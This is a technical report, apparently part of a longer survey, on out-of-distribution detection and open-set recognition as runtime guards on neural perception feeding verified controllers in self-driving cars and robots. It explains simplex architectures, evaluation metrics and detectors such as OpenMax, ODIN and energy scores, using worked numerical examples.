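# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as guards on perception in verified systems

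## Why put a detector in front of a verified controller

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data while the model is in use. In the related task of open-set recognition, a classifier sorts inputs into the classes it has learned and rejects those that belong to none of them. Both serve as safeguards in self-driving cars, drones and other robots, because a neural network that works well on familiar images can make serious errors on unfamiliar ones without any sign that something is wrong.

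A controller is software that turns an estimate of the surroundings into commands such as steering and braking. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a controller never causes a collision, given a stated model of the vehicle and stated assumptions about the information the controller receives. A controller with such a proof is called a verified controller. Its information often comes from a perception component, usually a neural network that reads camera images, and nobody has a comparable proof for that network. Engineers instead test the network on images much like its training images. A detector between the network and the controller is meant to catch images on which those tests don't reliably predict the network's performance.

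### From the camera to the brakes

A car's emergency braking system might use a network trained on images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. From each camera frame, the network produces an estimate, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The controller compares that distance with the distance the car needs to stop, and sets the brakes. The car's response then changes what the camera records in the next frame.

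Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write a loop of this kind as one equation:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x is the state of the car (its position, speed and distance to whatever is ahead), e stands for conditions such as fog and lighting, h is perception, g is the controller and f is the physics of the car. A proof can cover g and f, since g is code with a definite meaning and f is a set of equations of motion, but engineers only test h.

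For an idea of what the proved part looks like, consider the robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, by Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016). Using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, they showed that a robot never drives into an obstacle even if it measures its own position with an error of up to Δ. The robot may carry on only while the measured gap exceeds a safe distance. For an obstacle that stands still and a vehicle that holds its speed until it brakes, their condition comes down to:

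measured gap > v²/2b + εv + Δ

where v is the speed, b the braking deceleration and ε the longest time between two control decisions. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with b at 7.5 metres per second squared, ε at 0.2 seconds and Δ at 1 metre, the safe distance is 15 + 3 + 1 = 19 metres. Mitsch and colleagues put the error in the robot's own position, but an error in the position of the obstacle alters the gap in the same way.

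Now suppose the obstacle is a horse and perception places it 5 metres too far away. At a measured gap of just over 19 metres, the controller lets the car continue for one more cycle, although the true gap is 14 metres. The car travels 3 metres before it starts braking, brakes over the remaining 11, and hits the horse at about 28 km/h. The proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions failed, and Mitsch and colleagues note that a proof cannot show whether its model is realistic. The problem is worse if the network doesn't report the horse at all, because the controller then has no gap to compare and no value of Δ describes the error.

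### Why the proof assumes a limit on error

A stronger proof would cover the network too, by proving a statement such as "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports the pedestrian at the right distance". As Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS*, such a statement requires a description of all images that contain pedestrians, in every weather and from every camera angle, and no exact description exists. A rule that identified those images without mistakes would itself be the perception system that the engineers had set out to build.

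Definitions in words do not help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but the dictionary entry for "person" leads only to "human", and looking up further words never reaches one that needs no definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a definition by parts, with a head, a torso, arms and legs, and finds each part as hard to specify as the whole.

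A simulator can supply the definition, because its settings include the number and position of the pedestrians. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore propose proving properties for every image that the simulator can generate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to the whole control loop, replacing real perception with a surrogate model. These proofs apply to simulated or surrogate observations, so somebody still has to show that observations on the road are similar enough.

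Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle rather than the network. "Keep a minimum distance from every object", for example, is easy to state precisely. Engineers then work out the assumptions under which that property holds and monitor them on the road. To find these assumptions, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks the controller with perfect perception, which exposes faults unrelated to the network. It then derives which estimates perception can give without causing the controller to violate the property.

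Miao and colleagues use a version of this idea called a perception contract, which gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state of the car. The controller must stay safe whichever permitted estimate it receives, and the real network must never give an estimate outside the set. The first condition can be proved, while the evidence for the second comes from a comparison with data. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing, and a closely related idea for an aircraft taxiing by camera. In the adaptive cruise control simulations of Miao and colleagues, 45 scenarios with real networks in the loop ended in safety violations. A correction based on contracts restored safety in 33 of them, and they attribute the other failures to contracts that did not fully match the network.

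A limit on perception error therefore replaces the specification that nobody can write, and it must be stated with the region where it holds. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) derives such a limit by assuming that the error changes no faster than a certain rate near the training points, so the limit holds only near those points.

### A horse on the road

Even production cars have trouble with large animals. According to Volvo Cars' *Speed reduction option with assistance at risk of collision*, a page of driver's documentation, the brake assistance can cut the car's speed by up to 60 km/h for a vehicle ahead, 50 for a cyclist and 45 for a pedestrian, but by only 15 for a large animal. With that reduction, a car travelling at 54 km/h would still hit the animal at 39 km/h or more. The Volvo system is designed to respond to large animals, but the network in the running example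 has no class for them, so it may report the horse as a cyclist, misjudge its distance, or treat it as background.

Failing to classify an obstacle is less serious than missing or ignoring it. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that a vehicle can avoid an obstacle without classifying it, as long as it can locate the space the obstacle occupies. They also reviewed four fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system did not detect the object in its path (a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator). In the fourth, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and therefore ignored her.

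The controller also cannot rely on the network's output to show when an input is difficult. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes how networks tend to make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. A guard therefore runs alongside the network and checks whether the controller may use each perception output. When the guard rejects an output, a fallback takes over, such as braking, using another sensor or handing control to a driver.

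### Scores, thresholds and two measures of quality

A detector gives each input a score, and in this report a higher score means a more novel input. The guard accepts an input if its score is at or below a threshold and rejects it otherwise. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. There are several kinds of novelty, but for now it is enough to consider a new kind of object. The table lists ten invented inputs in order of score.

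| Score | Scene | ID or OOD | Perception error within 1 metre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Car ahead in daylight | ID | Yes |
| 0.15 | Pedestrian on a crossing | ID | Yes |
| 0.22 | Cyclist | ID | Yes |
| 0.30 | Horse from behind | OOD | No: 5 metres too far away |
| 0.35 | Car ahead in shadow | ID | Yes |
| 0.41 | Tractor | OOD | Yes |
| 0.55 | Pedestrian half hidden by a van | ID | No: missed |
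| 0.62 | Horse from the side | OOD | No: missed |
| 0.78 | Fallen tree | OOD | No: missed |
| 0.90 | Overturned trailer | OOD | No: missed |

With the threshold at 0.40, the guard accepts four of the five ID inputs and one of the five OOD inputs, the horse from behind, and rejects the other five. The only false alarm is the tractor, if a false alarm is the rejection of an input that perception would have handled correctly. Many studies instead count every rejected ID input as a false alarm. The only false alarm under that definition would be the half-hidden pedestrian, but the network had missed the pedestrian, so that rejection was useful.

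Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has five OOD and five ID inputs, which make 25 pairs. The horse from behind scores higher than three of the ID inputs, the tractor higher than four, and each of the last three OOD inputs higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

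A guard in a car needs a fixed threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the guard accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold rises to 0.55. The guard then also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, the horse from behind and the tractor, which gives an FPR95 of 40% for a detector with an AUROC of 0.88.

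Two conventions can confuse readers of this literature. Many papers use a confidence score that falls as inputs become stranger, and treating it as a score that rises turns an AUROC of 0.88 into 0.12. The false positive rate (FPR) can also be misread. ID inputs are normally the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, which is a missed detection, not a false alarm. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 measures how often ID inputs are rejected.

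### The simplex arrangement

Engineers were switching to simpler components when complex ones were in doubt before they applied the idea to neural networks. In the simplex architecture, as Chow, Richmond and colleagues describe it in *Certified Control*, two control subsystems run in parallel. One performs well but is hard to verify. The other is conservative, and its designers have carefully established its behaviour. The designers define a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the conservative subsystem can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The conservative subsystem takes over at the edge of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 has a related design, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

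Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, count the safety monitor that switches between the controllers as a third component. They built this architecture for an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and name out-of-distribution detection as a possible monitor for future work. Their monitor can return control to the complex controller once conditions allow, whereas the simple controller keeps control permanently in the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019).

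Current proposals still build on Simplex. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) place a verified safe controller behind learned components, which can take actions such as emergency braking or hovering. They also caution that a threshold calibrated by testing provides evidence but not a formal guarantee, and this limitation applies to any detector.

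A guard on perception needs a different kind of fallback from classic simplex, which protects against a bad controller. Chow and colleagues observe that both controllers in classic simplex receive sensor data that the same perception software has already interpreted, so the safety of the whole system still depends on that software. If the network misses the horse, the simple controller also receives data showing an empty road. A fallback for rejected images must therefore work without the network's output for those images. Bansal and colleagues use a geometric algorithm, whose limits they can analyse, on lidar (laser ranging) data. The car in the example might slow down while a radar measures the gap.

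### The argument in four premises

A detector measures how novel an input is, but the proof needs a limit on error. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, note that it is unclear how far an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign undermines a guarantee against collisions. The case for putting a detector in front of a verified controller therefore has to show how novelty relates to error.

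1. Bound: the controller keeps the system safe if perception error stays within a stated limit.
2. Generalisation: perception error stays within that limit on inputs like the training data.
3. Detection: the detector accepts only inputs like the training data.
4. Fallback: the system is safe after the detector rejects an input.

Conclusion: the system is safe whether or not its inputs are familiar.

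The conclusion follows because the guard either accepts or rejects each input. If it accepts, the input is familiar (by Detection), so the error is within the limit (by Generalisation) and the system is safe (by Bound). If it rejects, the system is safe by Fallback.

Bound is false if the model behind the proof is wrong, for instance because a wet road allows less braking than the equations assume. Generalisation is false if the network misses an ordinary pedestrian in a scene like thousands in its training data. Detection fails when a horse receives a low score and the guard accepts the image. Fallback fails if the rejection comes too late for the car to stop, or if sudden braking on a clear motorway causes a rear-end collision.

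## What counts as an unfamiliar input

A horse on the road and a pedestrian in fog are both unfamiliar to a network trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians in clear weather. The horse is an example of semantic shift, because it belongs to a class that the training data never contained. The pedestrian belongs to a known class but looks different, which is an example of covariate shift. Covariate shift changes how often each kind of image occurs, but not the correct label for any given image.

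*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an image of a horse in fog has both. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a pure covariate shift. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some count all such images as ID, because they want the network to cope with them, while others count them all as OOD. More recent work sorts them by whether the network classifies them correctly.

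*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) relates several research fields that study unfamiliar inputs under different names. Anomaly detection looks for departures from a defined normal state, such as a scratch on a factory part, and does not sort the normal items into classes. Outlier detection searches a complete dataset for odd items, so it suits data cleaning better than perception in a moving car. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem. The main difference is how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and hold back the rest as unknowns, while OOD researchers take their unknowns from other datasets.

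### Outside the specification, the data or the model's ability

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers intend the system to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show how the ODD differs from what the training data covers. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may have too few examples. Even with adequate data, a network may fail to learn a sign because of how it was trained.

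Simple rules based on a clock, a satellite position or a rain sensor can detect many ODD violations. They would not detect the horse, which can turn up on a dry road in daylight. The training data may not match the ODD either. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 64% of 12,212 training images for a runway detector were inside its ODD.

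*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model scope of a network f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the road and the ODD stay the same. For a verified controller, it is sensible to count an output as correct if the perception error stays within the limit assumed in the proof.

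### Open space risk

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, however little the input resembles its training data. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal account of this problem. In one of its examples, a classifier learns a flat boundary that separates dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier labels anything on the dog side as a dog, however far it is from the boundary, so it labels a raccoon as a dog too.

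They call the region far from all training data open space. For a recogniser f that outputs 1 when it accepts an input as a dog and 0 otherwise, the open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where O is the open space and S is a large ball that contains both O and the dogs in the training data. The ratio is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from any known dog. Suppose, for illustration, that the recogniser uses a single measurement, that the training dogs fill the range from 0 to 10, and that S extends to 100. Accepting everything from 0 to 100 gives an open space risk of 90/100, or 0.9. Scheirer and colleagues add a second boundary on the far side of the dogs. If it stands at 12, the risk falls to 2/12, or about 0.17.

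A recogniser that accepted almost nothing could have a very low open space risk and be useless. They therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk by volume rather than probability because nobody knows how often unknown classes will appear or what they will look like. A recogniser with a low open space risk can therefore still accept most inputs from an unknown class, such as horses, if those inputs fall in the small region it accepts.

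### OpenMax

Most classifiers end with softmax, a function that turns the logits (raw class scores) into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the known classes share that total, so softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax as the first open-set method for deep networks. OpenMax replaces softmax with a version that includes an unknown class. Engineers complete steps 1 and 2 in advance, and steps 3 to 5 run on each new image.

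1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. Each image has a logit for every class, so the average for cyclists also records how strongly a typical cyclist resembles a pedestrian or a car.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. The curve converts any distance into a probability that an image is an outlier for that class.
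3. For a new image, take the classes with the highest logits (ten in their main experiment) and find the outlier probability for each.
4. Reduce each of these logits by a share equal to the outlier probability times a rank factor. With α classes under revision, the factor for the class in place i is (α − i)/α. The sum of everything removed becomes the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to the known classes and the unknown class together. Reject the image if "unknown" comes out highest, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

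The procedure above follows the paper's text. In step 4, the paper's formula instead uses one minus the outlier probability, which would leave the score of a distant image intact.

Suppose the horse from behind produces logits of 10 for cyclist, 4 for pedestrian and 2 for car. Softmax gives "cyclist" a probability of 99.7%. Suppose also that the outlier probabilities are 0.9 for cyclist and 0.6 for pedestrian. OpenMax revises all three classes, so the rank factors are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. It removes 6 from the cyclist logit and 0.8 from the pedestrian logit, which leaves 4, 3.2 and 2 for the known classes, and it gives the 6.8 it removed to the unknown class. "Unknown" then has a probability of 91%, and the guard rejects the image.

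Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, a network trained on 1,000 classes. Of the 80,000 test images, 50,000 showed those classes, 15,000 showed other classes, and 15,000 were synthetic patterns designed to make a network assign them a class with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold on its probabilities, a gain of 4.3%, and 9,847 more than the unmodified network.

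Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on OpenMax's unknown probability limits open space risk, but they measure distance between sets of logits, not between images. A horse whose logits resemble a typical cyclist's therefore counts as close to the training data, however different it looks to a person. They acknowledge that OpenMax will probably accept unknown classes that are slight variants of known ones, and many later detectors have the same weakness.

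### Hard cases

The horse is OOD by every definition that includes semantic shift. The pedestrian in fog is harder to place. The image is ID if the training set contained enough fog, and it falls outside the ODD if the engineers excluded fog, so both can be true. Fog also varies in density. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened test images and found that at one level a network's accuracy had dropped by about 13% but was still above 80%. They see no obvious point at which such images become OOD.

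Definitions of semantic shift differ on whether a cyclist carrying a ladder counts. Yang and colleagues define it by labels, so this case does not count, because the correct label is still "cyclist". Dario and colleagues also include new attributes of known objects and unusual interactions between objects, which would cover the ladder. If the ladder sticks out 1.5 metres behind the bicycle and the network reports the distance to the rear wheel, the controller receives a gap that is 1.5 metres too long, which exceeds the 1-metre limit in the earlier example. A classifier's test would still count this image as a success because the label is right.

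Familiarity and correctness can also come apart completely, as the ten invented scenes from the previous section show when sorted by both.

| | Error within 1 metre | Larger error, or object missed |
|---|---|---|
| **ID** | Car in daylight; pedestrian on a crossing; cyclist; car in shadow | Pedestrian half hidden by a van |
| **OOD** | Tractor | Horse from behind; horse from the side; fallen tree; overturned trailer |

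A perfect novelty detector rejects everything in the bottom row, while a guard that stopped every error and nothing else would reject everything in the right-hand column. In this example, the novelty detector stops four of the five errors and also rejects one input that would not have caused an error.

### Judging a guard by the errors it stops

Guérin and colleagues argue that the right-hand column is the real target and that OOD detection is only a substitute. To test how good a substitute it is, they paired each of three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), used as ID data, with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained images that were blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness, and three contained images altered to deceive the network. Using two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

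They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known ID and OOD labels, and measured the share of the network's errors it would stop. Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the median share was below 93%, and the remaining errors were all on ID images. The share was lower still for altered images, and the detector also rejected many of these that the network had classified correctly. It never rejected a correctly classified image from a new class, because a classifier cannot give the right label to a class it doesn't have. But if a controller needs only distances, the detector could reject correct outputs on new classes too, since a network can locate a tractor correctly even if it has no class for tractors.

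The 93% figure depends on the mix of images in the test, and novel objects are much rarer on a road. If one image in 1,000 is OOD, and the network fails on all OOD images and 1% of ID images, then in a million images it makes 1,000 errors on OOD images and 9,990 on ID images. A perfect novelty detector would stop about 9% of these errors.

Guérin and colleagues also ran six real detectors through the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether they counted the network's errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images, so an engineer who chose a guard from OOD results alone could pick the wrong one. The study also found that leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong slightly improves detectors that learn from its training data. For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from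 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar conclusion independently. They object that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong. They compared methods from several fields by the errors left among accepted images, and the simple baseline of using the classifier's highest softmax probability did best overall. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes the opposite mistake. None of the seven detectors in that study could reject a large share of images of new classes without also rejecting many correctly classified images with a covariate shift.

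### Why reject inputs that the network would have survived

Engineers can define novelty without knowing what the network will get wrong, which gives it a practical advantage as a target. Dario and colleagues note that finding the full model scope would require the true answer for every possible input. A list of the training classes is available before training and stays valid after retraining. Jaeger and colleagues accept labels based on novelty for anomaly detection, where there is often no classifier whose errors could be counted. The advantage is smaller for covariate shifts. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) decline to set a fixed boundary for OOD inputs, because drawing one in advance would presuppose a perfect detector.

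Anthony and colleagues also defend rejecting some inputs that the network classifies correctly. In the medical images they study, ink marks or other artefacts can hide the features that a diagnosis depends on. A network may still give the correct diagnosis by coincidence, but they argue that a detector should flag the image because it did not contain enough information to support the answer. Yang and colleagues also accept that in high-risk uses a model may have to reject anything that departs from its training data.

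The same reasoning applies to the tractor. The network located it to within a metre, but the engineers have no test results for tractors and so no grounds to expect the same accuracy with the next one. If the system accepted the tractor, the argument for its safety would therefore no longer cover it. Rejecting the tractor is a reasonable precaution, provided that the fallback is safe and the car doesn't brake for every tractor it meets.

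This defence covers the table cell containing the tractor, but not the half-hidden pedestrian. People half hidden by vans are common in the training data, so even a perfect novelty detector would accept the pedestrian as familiar.

### What this does to Generalisation

One half-hidden pedestrian is enough to make the second premise false, and no improvement in novelty detection can repair it.

Detectors built to catch errors also still miss many of them. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set their detectors to accept 90% of the ID images that a network classified correctly, then measured how many misclassified ID images they caught. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 5% to 24%. Rejecting one image in ten at random would have caught about 10%, so the weakest detector did worse than chance. On German traffic signs,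 the detectors caught 22% to 50%.

Engineers could rewrite Detection to require that the guard accept only inputs inside the model scope. Generalisation would then be true by definition, but the guard would have to recognise every error without knowing the right answer. They could instead weaken Generalisation to a rate, such as an error within the limit on 99.9% of familiar images, but the conclusion would then hold only with some probability. Engineers also couldn't treat each image as an independent trial to work out a rate per journey, because errors can persist across frames. A pedestrian half hidden in one frame is usually half hidden in the next, so the network may miss the same person for a second or more while the car keeps moving.

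## Scores based on the classifier's confidence

The simplest detectors use only the classifier's logits, which the network computes anyway. Engineers can add one to a finished network without retraining it or storing its training images.

Write f_k(x) for the logit of class k on image x. The softmax probability of class k is then

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The formulas below have their signs reversed where necessary, so that a higher score still means a more novel input.

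### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the network's confidence in its own answer:

novelty = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

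Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that a high softmax probability means little by itself. The exponential function turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability, so softmax rarely spreads probability evenly across the classes, even for a meaningless image. Their classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher, and a detector can work from that difference alone. The AUROC was 0.90 for separating noise from digits, 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 0.85 for separating handwritten digits from printed letters.

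In a separate test on familiar images, the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish correct from incorrect classifications was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two steps to this baseline and called the result ODIN. The first step divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

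p_k(x; T) = exp(f_k(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

Suppose a cyclist pushing a bicycle produces logits of 9 for cyclist, 8 for pedestrian and −5 for car, while an unfamiliar object produces 5, 3 and 3. Plain softmax gives a top probability of 73% for the cyclist and 79% for the object, so the cyclist looks more novel. At a temperature of T = 10, the figures are 46% and 38%, so the object correctly looks more novel. At high temperatures, the score depends mainly on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.5 for the cyclist and 2 for the object. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern in real images, where the "dog" logit for a photograph of a dog was close to the "cat" logit but far above the "truck" logit.

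The second step changes the image slightly:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

The gradient ∇_x shows which way to change each pixel to raise the top probability p_max. ODIN changes every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction and runs the network again. Liang and colleagues found that the gradient is usually larger for familiar images, so the network's confidence rises more for them.

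In the original test, on CIFAR-10 and crops from TinyImageNet, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012. But Liang and colleagues had chosen T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they then tested on. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, the method therefore used a separate ε for every OOD dataset. Engineers cannot tune a detector this way for kinds of objects they have not anticipated. However, Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little.

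The gain was much smaller when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. When a network was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested with the other 20 as unknowns, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### Maximum logit and energy

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The two invented images below show the information this can lose. Log-sum-exp is the logarithm of Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

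| Image | Logits (cyclist, pedestrian, car) | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cyclist | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 3, −4, −5 | 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 |

In both images the top logit leads the others by 7 and 8, so the softmax probabilities are identical and no threshold on them can separate the images. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because it scales both sets of gaps equally. LogitGap, a more recent score from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), can't separate the images either, because it measures the average gap between the top logit and the rest.

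Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the top logit directly:

novelty = −max_k f_k(x)

They were concerned with classifiers that have hundreds of classes, many of them alike. Softmax splits the probability among similar classes, so a familiar image can get a low confidence score just because its exact class is hard to determine. The image of the cyclist pushing a bicycle had this problem, but its top logit of 9 is well above the unfamiliar object's 5.

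On Places365, which has 365 types of scene, the average FPR95 was 53.0% with softmax and 36.6% with the maximum logit. Most of that improvement came from computer-generated blobs and images of textures. When the unknowns were other types of scene, the FPR95 was 88% with softmax and 89% with the maximum logit. The two scores were also almost equal on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also scored each pixel of simulated and real driving scenes, and the maximum logit did better than the other detectors they tried. Scoring pixels matters for a guard in a car because a network that outputs a list of objects has no confidence score for a horse it missed. If the network classifies every pixel instead, there are logits for the horse's pixels too.

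Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1, which makes the energy E the negative of log-sum-exp. The familiar cyclist has an energy of −9.0 and the unfamiliar object −3.0, so a guard that accepts only energies below −5 accepts the first and rejects the second. In a similar pair from their real data, an image from CIFAR-10 and a house number from SVHN had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

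They also derived how the three scores are related at T = 1:

log max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + max_k f_k(x)

For familiar images, the energy tends to be lower and the maximum logit higher, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. The equation also shows that, apart from sign, energy and maximum logit are nearly the same score when the network is confident. At a softmax probability of 0.999, they differ by 0.001.

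In the original tests, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0% with a CIFAR-10 network and from 80.4% to 73.6% with a CIFAR-100 network. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how likely an input is under the training distribution, because training lowers the energy of familiar images. The argument is incomplete because the usual training objective depends only on softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing the objective. Training therefore often produces a difference in energy between familiar and unfamiliar images, but the objective doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues widened this difference by also training on outliers.

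Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found that some training techniques for improving accuracy, such as blending images together, narrow the range of maximum logits and increase the overlap between the values for ID and OOD images.

Even a large average difference does not help with every input. The horse seen from behind in the OpenMax example had logits of 10, 4 and 2. Its energy is −10.0, lower than the cyclist's −9.0, so it looks more familiar and a guard based on energy accepts it.

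### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network becomes more confident, rather than less, as inputs move further from its training data.

A ReLU outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and the usual linear and pooling layers divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region l, the logits are linear in the input, f(x) = V_l x + a_l, where the matrix V_l has one row for each class.

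The theorem has one further condition, that no V_l contains two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and p_k(αx) approaches 1 as α grows. In other words, scaling up almost any input eventually makes the network as confident as one likes. The proof has four steps.

1. Follow the ray αx outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.
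2. Inside that last region, each logit is a straight-line function of α, and its slope is the product of x with that class's row of V_l.
3. Because the rows differ, one class has a steeper slope than all the others, except for a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie.
4. The lead of that class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak. If two rows were identical, the logits of two classes would differ by a constant throughout a region, which is hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

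A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the effect. Let x be the length of an object in metres, and let the logits be

pedestrian: 5 · max(0, 1 − x)

cyclist: 5 · max(0, x − 1)

The network has two linear regions, one on each side of 1 metre. It classifies an object 0.5 metres long as a pedestrian with 92% confidence, and one 1.8 metres long as a cyclist with 98%. For a lorry 12 metres long, the cyclist logit is 55 and the pedestrian logit is 0, so the network classifies the lorry as a cyclist and assigns "pedestrian" a probability of about 10⁻²⁴.

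Energy and maximum logit also fail here, because the lorry's top logit is 55, far above a real cyclist's 4. The theorem does not prove that they always fail, because it guarantees only that the gap between the top logit and the others grows, which can happen while all the logits decrease. If the two logits were −x and −3x, confidence would still approach 100% as x grew, but the energy would rise and the guard would reject the input.

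The theorem also doesn't apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images of random noise, multiplying them by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28 for each of four networks trained on different datasets. After the pixels were moved back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. These images were noise, however, and a photograph of a horse on a road is much closer to the training data.

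Other types of classifier do not have this flaw. Hein and colleagues proved that a network whose logits depend on distances from the training points gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all of those points.

### Which known class, or any known class?

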